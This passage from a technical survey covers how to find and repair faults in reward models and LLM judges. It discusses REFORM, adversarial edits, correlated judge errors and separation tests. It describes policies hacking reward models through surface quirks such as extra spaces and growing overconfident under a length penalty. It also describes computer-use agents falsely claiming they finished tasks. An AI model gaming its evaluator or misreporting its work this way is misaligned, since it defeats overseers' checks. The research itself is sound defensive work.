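Most responses have no such right answer, but a tester may know something about their source. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use this to search for failures without a rival reward model. Their method, REFORM, sets two conditions for a valid failure:

- The response must be clearly good or clearly bad by the preferences that the reward model is supposed to represent.
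- The reward model's score must contradict that.

To meet the first condition, they generate good responses with a policy trained on the preference data, and bad responses with a policy trained on the same data with every preference reversed. To meet the second, they let the reward model influence each word. For a good response that should score low, the program takes the five most likely next tokens according to the good policy and picks the token $t$ that minimizes

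$$r(x,y_{\text{so far}}+t)-\alpha\log\pi(t)$$

where $r$ is the score of the unfinished response, $\pi(t)$ is the token's probability, and $\alpha$ sets the price of an unlikely token. (The published formula has a plus sign, which would favour unlikely tokens and defeat the stated purpose of keeping the text fluent.) Suppose one token has a probability of 0.6 and would give a score of 0.5, while another has a probability of 0.1 and would give a score of −0.4. With $\alpha=1$, the totals are about 1.0 and 1.9, so the program picks the likely token. With $\alpha=0.2$, they are about 0.6 and 0.1, and it picks the token that lowers the score. For bad responses that should score high, the program uses the other policy and pushes the score up instead.

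Reward models are trained on complete responses, so their scores for unfinished ones are only approximate. Using these scores saves a great deal of work because it avoids training a policy to attack the reward model.

Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with random edits and with asking a language model to vary particular attributes of a response. REFORM was better at finding good responses that the reward model underrated, but the simpler methods were about as good at finding bad responses that the reward model overrated. Choosing from ten or more tokens instead of five produced more of these responses but made the text less readable.

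To repair the reward model, REFORM took the 5% of training pairs that the model ranked most confidently, generated a good and a bad variant for each, and trained a new model on the enlarged dataset. For one of two datasets about harmful requests, this increased the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790, compared with 340,296 for RRM. The paper then measured how much accuracy fell when test responses were padded with extra text or when harmful words in them were repeated, capitalized or misspelled. On average, accuracy fell less for REFORM's reward models than for ordinary ones or RRM's, though capitalization was a partial exception.

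Accuracy on unaltered pairs dropped slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, or by three and nine pairs out of 512. Training from scratch was important, because when the researchers only fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new pairs, its accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, close to guessing. Gemini rated policies trained with the repaired model at least as harmless as before.

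REFORM depends on knowing whether a policy is good or bad, but the search selects the policy's oddest responses, and even a good policy's oddest responses may not be good. In one published example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The dataset's preferred answer, glitter, scores 3.23, and its rejected answer, cat litter, scores 0.73. REFORM's variant is a rambling, misspelled refusal that scores −3.56. Pathmanathan and Huang count this as a good response that the reward model underrates, but many readers would agree with the low score. In another example, both of the dataset's answers help with a cyberattack, and the variant is a garbled refusal that scores below them. This is a failure of the reward model if the aim is to avoid harm. The researchers used Gemini and GPT-4 to check whether the variants were appropriate when measuring how well the search worked,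 but the retraining used the variants without this check. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label them first.

Both methods search among responses that a language model could plausibly write. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that optimized gibberish could outscore GPT-5's answers on a top-ranked reward model, while random text could not.

### Does retraining cure faults or move them?

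When an attack stops working after retraining, the reward model may have become more reliable in general, or it may only have learned to recognize that attack. A tester can distinguish the two by training against one kind of manipulation and testing with others. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) did this for reward models and two kinds of search engine component.

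They took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 on which all their reward models ranked the good response above three bad ones. A program then edited each bad response for up to 512 rounds to see if it could be made to outscore the good one. The edits were small changes to characters and words, token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients, or replacements that a language model rated plausible in context. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the good response and counted any rise in score as a failure. The table shows how often each manipulation succeeded, so lower is better.

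| Extra training against | Small edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Small edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Several kinds together | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Each kind of training protected best against the manipulation it used, and less well against the rest. No row is worse than the first, so in these tests the training did not make the reward models more vulnerable to any of the manipulations. But for rerankers, which sort search results, training against inserted sentences slightly raised the success rate of small edits, from 94.2% to 96.2%, and of gradient-guided swaps, from 97.9% to 100%.

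Nothing protected much against plausible swaps, though the combined training raised the average number of edits needed for success from 49 to 83. Tamber and colleagues count every edited response as still bad, but some of these successes may not be errors by the reward model. A program with hundreds of chances to replace a word with a plausible alternative could turn a wrong answer into a right one, and the reward model would then be correct to raise its score.

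They also trained policies against the hardened reward models. An LLM judge slightly preferred these policies' responses to those of policies trained with the ordinary reward model, by 46% to 43% or 46% to 40% depending on the KL penalty, with the rest ties. The policies trained against the hardened reward models also stayed closer to their starting point, which is consistent with less reward hacking.

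A reward model can pass all such tests and still have a fault that nobody tested for. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that repairing one bias can shift a policy's effort onto another. Their experiment used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that led RewardBench 2 and came last in PMDC. They trained a small Llama model against it, subtracting a penalty for long responses:

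$$r(x,y)-c\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response. With $c=8$, a response of 200 tokens loses 16 points. The table gives averages over four training runs per penalty. TriviaQA has open-ended factual questions, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its own TriviaQA answer is correct.

| Penalty $c$ | Mean length in tokens | Stated confidence | TriviaQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
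|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 188 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 170 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the responses, as intended. But the policy also became more confident while getting more TriviaQA questions wrong, and its confidence became less predictive of which answers were right. Training without the penalty produced none of these changes, so the penalty caused them. Lamparth and colleagues explain that phrases expressing doubt add length, and that reward models tend to treat confidence as a sign of quality. Removing those phrases therefore reduces the length penalty and also tends to raise the reward model's score.

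The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 0.15, and sounding surer doesn't by itself make an answer wrong. The researchers did not check whether confident responses received higher scores from the reward model at the end of training, or whether the policy had started refusing to answer. The size of the accuracy drop is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment does show that a correction can fix the problem it targets while making something else worse.

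A fixed test set may be unable to reveal this. In a simplified version of Lamparth and colleagues' mathematical example, each response has a length, a confidence and a true quality, all on the same scale. The reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the test set the three properties are unrelated, so the correction looks perfect. But in the starting policy's responses, length may have a correlation $\rho_{lc}$ with confidence and $\rho_{lq}$ with quality. After training with a KL penalty of $\beta$, the correction has changed average confidence and average quality by

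$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=-\frac{\rho_{lc}}{\beta},\qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}}=-\frac{\rho_{lq}}{\beta}$$

If $\beta=1$ and the policy's longer responses tend to be less confident and better, with correlations with length of −0.5 and 0.5, then removing the reward for length raises confidence by 0.5 and lowers quality by 0.5. If the longer responses instead tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5, the same correction raises quality by 0.5. The test set is the same in both cases, and so is every score computed from it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this holds even when the tester knows the true quality of every response in the test set. To tell the cases apart, the tester has to examine responses from policies optimized with and without the correction, and measure other properties as well as the corrected one.

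Tests of published corrections for length bias can likewise measure something different from what selection uses. Lamparth and colleagues applied one such correction to five reward models. Across all responses to a set of prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On mathematics problems, one of the corrected reward models picked a right answer from 64 candidates 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5% before the correction. They also surveyed 30 published studies of such corrections and found that none reported enough information to rule out a shift to another bias.

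Their experiments cover length penalties and similar corrections, not retraining on failures, so applying the argument to Adv-RM is an inference. Adv-RM teaches the reward model to reject whole responses instead of penalizing a single property, which might make substitution less likely. It also passes part of the test that Lamparth and colleagues recommend, because Bukharin and colleagues trained policies with the repaired reward model and found that they could be trained for longer before they got worse, without becoming much wordier. But they did not report whether those policies became more overconfident, as happened under the length penalty, or more inclined to flatter the user.

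## 2026: Disagreement among LLM judges and the errors they share

Researchers often use LLM judges to decide which reward model is right, but the judges make mistakes too. On one set of Adv-RM's attacks, for example, people judged 83% successful, while one LLM judge rated only 24% successful. A tester can look for such mistakes by comparing judges, but two judges sometimes disagree only by chance, and accurate judges often make the same errors.

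### Verdicts that change on a second run

An ordinary reward model gives the same response the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. An LLM judge writes its verdict as text and usually picks each word partly at random, so its verdict can change from run to run. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable word. The verdict can also change if the tester swaps the order of the responses or rewords the instructions.

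Testers can reach many judges only through a provider's interface, which gives no gradients, so they can't use the search that Wang and Simoncelli used in 2008. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report in *Reliability without Validity* that most of the providers they used don't reveal the probabilities behind a verdict either. The tester often gets only "A", "B" or "tie", with no margin.

Setting the temperature to zero does not make verdicts fully repeatable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at that setting. On the 500 prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5's flip rate was 0.13% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was between 5% and 10%. Gemini's instability was concentrated in close calls. On the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once, its flip rate was about 40%. Ayyagari suspects rounding in parallel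 computation and the way cloud services route requests, but did not isolate the cause.

Much of this noise averages out when a benchmark ranks whole models. Gemini put the same models in the top places in all ten runs. But a search for disagreement relies on individual verdicts, so it also picks up the unstable ones. Suppose two judges normally disagree on 60 of 1,000 pairs, and each gives the opposite of its usual verdict on a random 5% of pairs. A single run will show about 144 disagreements, but 89 of them, more than half, will be noise on pairs where the judges normally agree.

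The noise can be much worse on close pairs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI judges compared 29 pairs of responses 50 times each at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. Switching to equivalent instructions changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. Matching the 50-run majority with 95% probability took 11 runs, while Ayyagari recommends at least five. Yagubyan chose pairs whose responses were similar in quality and shuffled their order between runs, so these figures describe difficult comparisons and include the effect of order.

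Repetition alone can't reveal a preference for one position. A judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and measured position bias by showing pairs in both orders and computing

$$\left|P(\text{first response wins})-0.5\right|$$

Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, almost the maximum of 1, but a position bias of 0.192, so one position won about 69% of the time instead of 50%. To establish that two judges really disagree, a tester must run both several times with the responses in both orders and check that they consistently prefer different responses. The share of runs that a response wins can also roughly substitute for the missing margin.

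### Judging whether a computer agent finished its task

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on records of AI agents operating computers. Each record contains the task, screenshots, and the agent's actions and stated reasoning. The judge decides whether the agent completed the task. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models worked on websites and on Windows, Ubuntu and Android machines. Three people independently labelled each of the 1,019 records, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements. The agent succeeded in 43% of the records.

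The judges were 27 vision-language models that by default saw the last five screenshots and the text of every step. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 89.7% of the records and GPT-5.5 on 89.5%. On a subset of 284 difficult records, Claude was right on 69.7% and GPT-5.5 on 67.3%. About 70% of the runs in that subset had failed, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have done about as well as Claude.

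Running the same judge again at a temperature of 0.7 changed 6–9% of its verdicts. This noise level helps in interpreting other changes. Showing the judges different screenshots changed 5–7% of verdicts, which could be mostly chance, whereas removing the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7%. (The main tests picked the most probable word each time, so their own noise may have been lower than 6–9%.)

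To measure agreement between judges, Sun and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random but kept its overall rate of "yes" answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Among the top judges, kappa was about 0.71. If two judges each accept half of the records, $p_e$ is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.71 means they agree on 85.5% of the records and disagree on 14.5%.

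A majority vote of three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge, because the judges tended to err on the same records. The most common error was accepting an unfinished task as complete. Across all judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the judges relying on the agent's own account, which may end with a claim of success.

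They also report that for 99% of the records, at least one judge in the pool was right. This suggests that few errors are common to every judge, but the figure is easy to inflate, because a pool with one judge that accepts everything and another that rejects everything would score 100%.

Sun and colleagues then used agreement to choose training data for their reward models, keeping only records on which strong judges were nearly unanimous. This removes many doubtful labels but keeps the wrong labels on failed runs that all the judges accept. The researchers added a second training stage aimed at false claims of success.

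### Citations that some judges accept and others reject

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) asked judges to check the sources cited in a long report on 25 topics, from calculus to beekeeping. The researchers had altered about 60% of the claims, for example by changing a date or citing an unrelated page. For each of 624 claims with a citation, a judge decided whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim, for a total of 1,248 decisions.

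Six LLM judges answered all the questions, and a human reviewer then went through their decisions to produce the final labels. The judges were unanimous on 870 decisions and split on 378. Only one judge dissented in 44% of the splits, and the judges divided evenly in 12%.

Most of the splits (263) were about relevance. They arose most often when a source covered the right topic but contradicted the claim. One altered claim calls a Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that describes it as infinite. The judges are instructed to check both whether the source discusses the same topic and whether it provides "supporting information", so either answer is defensible. Choosing a better judge won't fix such a disagreement, because the fault is in the instructions.

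Leung and colleagues then compared eight judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, two of which had also helped produce the labels. Pairs of judges agreed on between 76.9% and 93.6% of decisions. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed least, mostly because Claude was stricter. GPT-5.4-mini answered "yes" 49.2% of the time and Claude 28.4%. They disagreed on 23.1% of decisions, so GPT-5.4-mini must have said "yes" and Claude "no" in about 95% of those.

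All eight judges were too strict about relevance. According to the final labels, 79.3% of the sources were relevant, but the judges accepted only 42.9% to 72.0%. Comparing the judges with one another would show which was strictest, but not that all of them were too strict.

The reviewer confirmed the 870 unanimous decisions but may have missed errors that the labelling judges shared. The reviewer was checking existing verdicts rather than labelling the citations from scratch, and people may be less likely to notice an error when six judges have already agreed on it.

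### What disagreement misses

A short calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions, with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and are wrong together on a share $c$ of cases. They disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements is

$$d=e_1+e_2-2c$$

If two judges each err on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases and they disagree on 18%. If both are instead wrong on 7%, each is wrong alone on only 3%, so they disagree on 6%. A search for disagreements then misses 70% of each judge's errors.

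| Both wrong | Disagree | Share of each judge's errors missed | Wrong verdicts among agreed cases | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 10% | 1.2% | 0 |
| 4% | 12% | 40% | 4.5% | 0.33 |
| 7% | 6% | 70% | 7.4% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0% | 100% | 10% | 1 |

The last column measures how strongly one judge's errors predict the other's. For two judges with the same error rate $e$ it is

$$\rho=\frac{c-e^2}{e(1-e)}$$

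A tester who sees only the verdicts can calculate $d$ but not $c$. If the judges disagree on 6% of cases, they could both be wrong on 7%, or each could be wrong on 3% and never on the same case. To tell which is true, the tester needs correct answers for at least some of the cases on which the judges agree.

The OSReward figures allow a rough estimate of how often two judges are wrong together. If each judge errs on about 10.5% of records and they disagree on 14.5%, both must be wrong on about 3.3%, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent. Checking only the records where they disagree would miss about 30% of each judge's errors.

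### How often judges err together

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured error correlation directly. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. They were 91–93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With that correlation, two judges that each err on 8% of pairs would both be wrong on 4.8% and disagree on 6.5%. Looking for disagreements would therefore miss about 60% of each judge's errors, close to the result in the 7% row of the table. Five small open-weight models had an average accuracy of 66%, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.20.

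Larger panels suffer from the same problem. The effective number of judges in a panel of $n$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

which is the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, no panel could be worth more than about 2.6, however large.

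The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best judge was right on 71.8%. The judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items. People often disagree about these sentences too, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

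Judges can share errors even if they work in very different ways. JEV, the judge that Li and colleagues compared with GPT-6, returns probabilities and writes no reasoning. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared JEV with three LLM judges on human-rated material. On 84 of JEV's most confident errors, 242 of the LLM judges' 252 verdicts (96%) repeated JEV's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent.

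Some of these may also be differences of convention. The human raters followed each benchmark's own instructions, which the judges did not see. When JEV was confidently wrong about an item that several people had rated, those people had usually disagreed with one another.

Faulty labels can also make judges seem to share errors. Suppose two judges each err on 6% of cases, independently of each other, and 2% of the labels are wrong. On most of the mislabelled cases both judges are right, but the benchmark counts both as wrong, so they appear to be wrong together about 3.5 times as often as expected by chance. The effect is larger for more accurate judges. RewardBench 2 could have this problem because its factuality labels come partly from LLM judges. Kohli used the first RewardBench for that reason and still found a correlation of 0.44.

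*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) uses agreement among three vision-language models to find benchmark labels that may be wrong. When all three models give the same answer and the label differs, the audit flags the question for human review. It does not correct the label automatically, because models also share errors. When two of the models were both wrong by the benchmark's labels, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% by chance.

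### Different judges, checkable answers and human review

There is little evidence that using judges from different companies reduces shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of judges from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.40 between Gemini judges and 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers.

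Differences in ability had a larger effect. The errors of frontier and small open-weight judges had an average correlation of only 0.07. But a weak judge makes so many errors of its own that most disagreements say nothing new about the strong one. Take a frontier judge that errs on 80 of 1,000 cases. Using the correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured, the expected results are roughly:

| Second judge | Disagreements to check | Frontier judge's errors found |
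|---|---|---|
| Another frontier judge, 92% accurate | 65 | 32 |
| Small open-weight judge, 66% accurate | 348 | 44 |

The weaker judge helps find 12 more errors, but people have to check 283 more cases. That may be worthwhile for a tester looking for rare failures, but adding weaker judges is a poor way to improve a majority vote. On the RewardBench 2 pairs, the majority vote of the three frontier judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a panel of six frontier and five open-weight judges. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

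More elaborate ways of combining verdicts have not helped much either. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised Kohli's panel from 72.0% to 72.2%. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated sending JEV's least confident verdicts to an LLM judge. This saved money but never beat the best single judge's accuracy by more than 2.7 points. The combination beats the LLM judge only on cases where JEV is confident and right and the LLM judge is wrong. There were few of these cases because the two made mostly the same errors.

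When a program can determine the right answer to a task, it can catch an error that every judge makes. The citation study included one such question, whether the cited link worked, which a simple web request answered. Checkable tasks can also show differences between judges that preference data hides. Norman and colleagues measured how well judges matched the labels of MT-Bench, which records human preferences, and JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. Kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench.

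A judge's results on checkable tasks may not carry over to tasks whose answers can't be checked. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. To know how well a judge grades poems or advice, a tester still needs human verdicts on them.

People therefore need to review some of the cases on which judges agree, and a random sample gives an estimate of how often the shared verdict is wrong. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) reports such a check. Two LLM judges decided whether AI tutors' replies were sycophantic, meaning that they tried to please the student instead of correcting them. The researchers reviewed all 530 disagreements and a random 100 of the cases on which the judges agreed. In 10 of those 100, both judges had passed a reply that people considered sycophantic. Reviewing only the disagreements would have missed all 10. With a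 sample of this size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

All ten errors were in the same direction. People also ruled that 520 of the 530 disputed replies were sycophantic, so when the judges disagreed, the more lenient one was nearly always wrong. A tester can use a pattern like this to decide where to look next, in this case among the other replies that both judges had passed.

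A fairly small sample can reveal a serious problem. For the two judges with 10% error rates, reviewers should find about one error in 100 cases where the judges agree if their errors are independent, and about seven if both are wrong on 7% of all cases. Reviewers should work without seeing the judges' verdicts. They also need to be reliable, since a reviewer who misreads 5% of the cases would produce about five false alarms per hundred. Luo and colleagues had three people check PMDC's judge, but only on pairs chosen because reward models disagreed about them.

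Reviewers could find more errors by concentrating on suspicious cases. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) tests a risk score called SCUR on items where at least 80% of judges agree. On all five benchmarks, SCUR distinguished wrong verdicts from right ones better than the other methods tested. But cases chosen for their high risk would overstate the error rate, so they can't replace the random sample.

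## How to build a separation test for reward models and judges

A separation test searches for responses on which two evaluators disagree, has people decide which evaluator is wrong, and then looks for the cause of the error. Researchers have tried most of its parts, but in separate studies. PMDC, for example, left the verdicts to an LLM judge and did not test causes. A full test would go through these steps:

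1. Choose the evaluators and write down which prompts and responses they are supposed to handle.
2. Put their scores into a form that allows comparison.
3. Choose a rule for what counts as a disagreement.
4. Search for pairs of responses that fit the rule.
5. Have people judge those pairs together with randomly chosen ones.
6. Confirm each fault on fresh cases, then test its suspected cause by editing responses.

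### Choosing opponents

Two evaluators can have the same benchmark score and still disagree a lot. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by fine-tuning each of five pretrained models five times. On a summarization task, the smallest models averaged 65.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But when two of these models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate each other's picks.

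Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that ten leading open-weight reward models favour different human values depending on their base model. Reward models built on different base models are therefore more useful to test against each other. Choosing LLM judges from different companies helps less, because such judges often make the same errors.

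### Why scores for different prompts are not comparable

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on margins, so it stays the same, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, when a reward model's scores shift by any function of the prompt:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+C(x)$$

The extra term $C(x)$ cancels in every margin, so more data of the same kind doesn't determine what it should be. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit even infinite data equally well.

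A separation test for reward models can't use gMAD's bins, which group images from different scenes by score and treat equal scores as a claim of equal quality. Preference data don't determine how a reward model's scores compare across prompts. Suppose a model gives a score of 3 to both a sound answer about tax and a weak poem. The two would share a bin, and readers who found the tax answer much better would seem to prove the model wrong. But subtracting 2 from every score for the poem's prompt would put the two responses in different bins without changing the model's loss, its best-of-n choices or the best policy under a KL penalty.

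Exceptions include reward models that learn from ratings of single responses, for toxicity or factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues note that such ratings determine the models' absolute scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also finds no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt. Training on comparisons across prompts would make scores for different prompts comparable.

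A tester can still use the equal-score test on an ordinary reward model by comparing responses to the same prompt. This requires many responses per prompt, because five give only 10 pairs, and few of those will get equal scores from one model and very different scores from another. Forty responses give 780 pairs. Using the test this way on reward models is still a proposal.

Margins also need a comparable scale across models. PMDC rescales each model by its highest and lowest score over all prompts, so the arbitrary $C(x)$ affects the result. Suppose A's and B's margins never exceed 5, but A's average score is the same for every prompt while B's varies by 20 points. A's total range may be 5 and B's 25. A margin of 5 then becomes 1.0 for A and 0.2 for B, although nothing in the preference data supports that difference. Dividing each model's margins by their typical size on random pairs of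 responses to the same prompt would avoid the problem, though this too is untested. For a judge that gives only verdicts, the share of repeated runs that a response wins, with the pair shown in both orders, can replace the margin.

### Measuring how far apart two evaluators are

Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed distances between whole reward functions. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It removes the parts of each reward function that cannot affect which policy is best, then computes the correlation $\rho$ between what remains:

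$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones. EPIC was designed for agents that move through a series of states. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the removable part of the reward reduces to a term $C(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, so the tester can remove it by subtracting each prompt's average score before computing the correlation.

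Take four responses to one prompt:

| Response | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 4 | −2.1 | −0.6 |

Both columns already average zero. Their correlation is 0.52, which gives a distance of 0.49, compared with 0.71 for unrelated scores.

Standardizing matters because the raw difference between two reward functions doesn't show how differently they rank policies. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward function by a large number moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A reward function and its negative rank policies in opposite orders, but their values can be almost identical if both are close to zero.

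Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a policy can lose by optimizing the wrong reward function. The limit grows with $D$ and with a factor $K$, which reflects how much more often a situation occurs under optimized policies than in the test data. If a policy learns to give a kind of response that makes up one in a million test responses, $K$ is at least a million and the guarantee is nearly worthless. Skalse and colleagues object that this limit covers only optimal policies. Their own distances give upper and lower limits on the worst-case loss, but computing them requires knowing how the environment responds to actions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC can evaluate learned rewards on inputs unlike their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

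Measuring the distance between evaluators can help a tester avoid comparing two near-copies, but it doesn't show which evaluator is right. Gleave and colleagues suggest that when reward models fall into clusters, the larger clusters are more likely to be correct. LLM judges share errors, which is a reason to doubt this.

### Three rules for choosing a pair

The four responses form six pairs, and three reasonable rules each select a different one:

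| Rule | Pair | A's margin | B's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference between margins | 1 and 4 | 3.1 for response 1 | 0.1 for response 1 |
| A nearly equal, B far apart | 1 and 2 | 0.1 for response 1 | 1.6 for response 2 |
| Confident opposite preferences | 1 and 3 | 0.8 for response 1 | 0.5 for response 3 |

PMDC uses the rule in the first row. The difference of 3.0 is by far the largest, although both models prefer response 1. The second row is MAD competition within a prompt, with A as the defender. The third adapts the minimum that Golan and colleagues used for controversial images. Among pairs that the models order differently, it picks the one with the largest value of

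$$\min\{|m_A|,\,|m_B|\}$$

The models also disagree about responses 1 and 2, but A's margin there is only 0.1, so that pair scores 0.1 against 0.5 for responses 1 and 3. What a human verdict can prove depends on the pair:

| Readers' verdict | Responses 1 and 4 | Responses 1 and 2 | Responses 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 clearly better | Both models have the right order | B has the wrong order; A missed the difference | B has the wrong order |
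| The other clearly better | Both models have the wrong order | A missed the difference and has the wrong order | A has the wrong order |
| No difference | A's large margin is wrong | B's large margin is wrong | Both models see a difference where readers see none |

Responses 1 and 3 are the best test of which model ranks responses correctly, because any clear verdict counts against exactly one model. Responses 1 and 2 are better for checking whether A fails to detect something that B detects.

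Models A and B both favour response 1 over response 4, so this pair can separate them only by how strongly people prefer response 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A predicts that 96% of people will choose response 1, and B predicts 52%. A panel of 20 people could distinguish these predictions, since the expected number of votes for response 1 is about 19 under A and 10 or 11 under B. A single vote for response 1 would be only slight evidence for A.

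The largest-difference rule also depends on scale. Doubling all of B's scores changes none of its preferences, but it makes the rule select responses 1 and 2, whose margins now differ by 3.3, over responses 1 and 4, whose margins differ by 2.9. The opposite-preference rule still selects responses 1 and 3. A different rescaling could change which disputed pair this rule selects, but could never make it select a pair that both models order the same way.

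### Finding the pairs

Researchers have searched for reward model failures in three main ways:

| Search | Cost | Realism | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting from a pool | Low: write and score the responses once | High: chatbots wrote every response | Faults that existing responses trigger |
| Rewriting by a language model | Moderate: many model calls, no training | Usually readable, sometimes odd | Variations that no chatbot in the pool produced |
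| Training a policy | High: a reinforcement learning run for each target | Often low | Entirely new kinds of response |

PMDC needed 50,000 scores to run ten reward models on its pool of 5,000 responses, which is much less work than training a policy. But a pool can't contain examples of every fault. Rewriting responses can expose more of them, as Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) show in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. A language model reads responses with their scores and suggests features that might raise the score. Other models add each feature to some responses and remove it from others, changing as little else as possible. The program keeps features that the reward model favors and an LLM judge disfavors, then requests variations on them.

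They tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model that came last in PMDC. For questions about politics, the search began with a single typo in one response. On average, typos lowered the reward model's score by 0.40 and repeated words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spaces between words raised it by 0.91. The next variation, triple spaces, raised the score by 0.41 on average, while the judge almost always preferred normal spacing. Responses with triple spaces would rarely appear in an ordinary pool.

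Training a policy can find faults that small edits miss. Adv-RM had only four attempts per prompt, while the two older attacks that Bukharin and colleagues compared it with never met the study's strict standard, even with 50. A sensible order is to start with a pool, then rewrite the most informative pairs, and train a policy only if the evaluator will be used for training.

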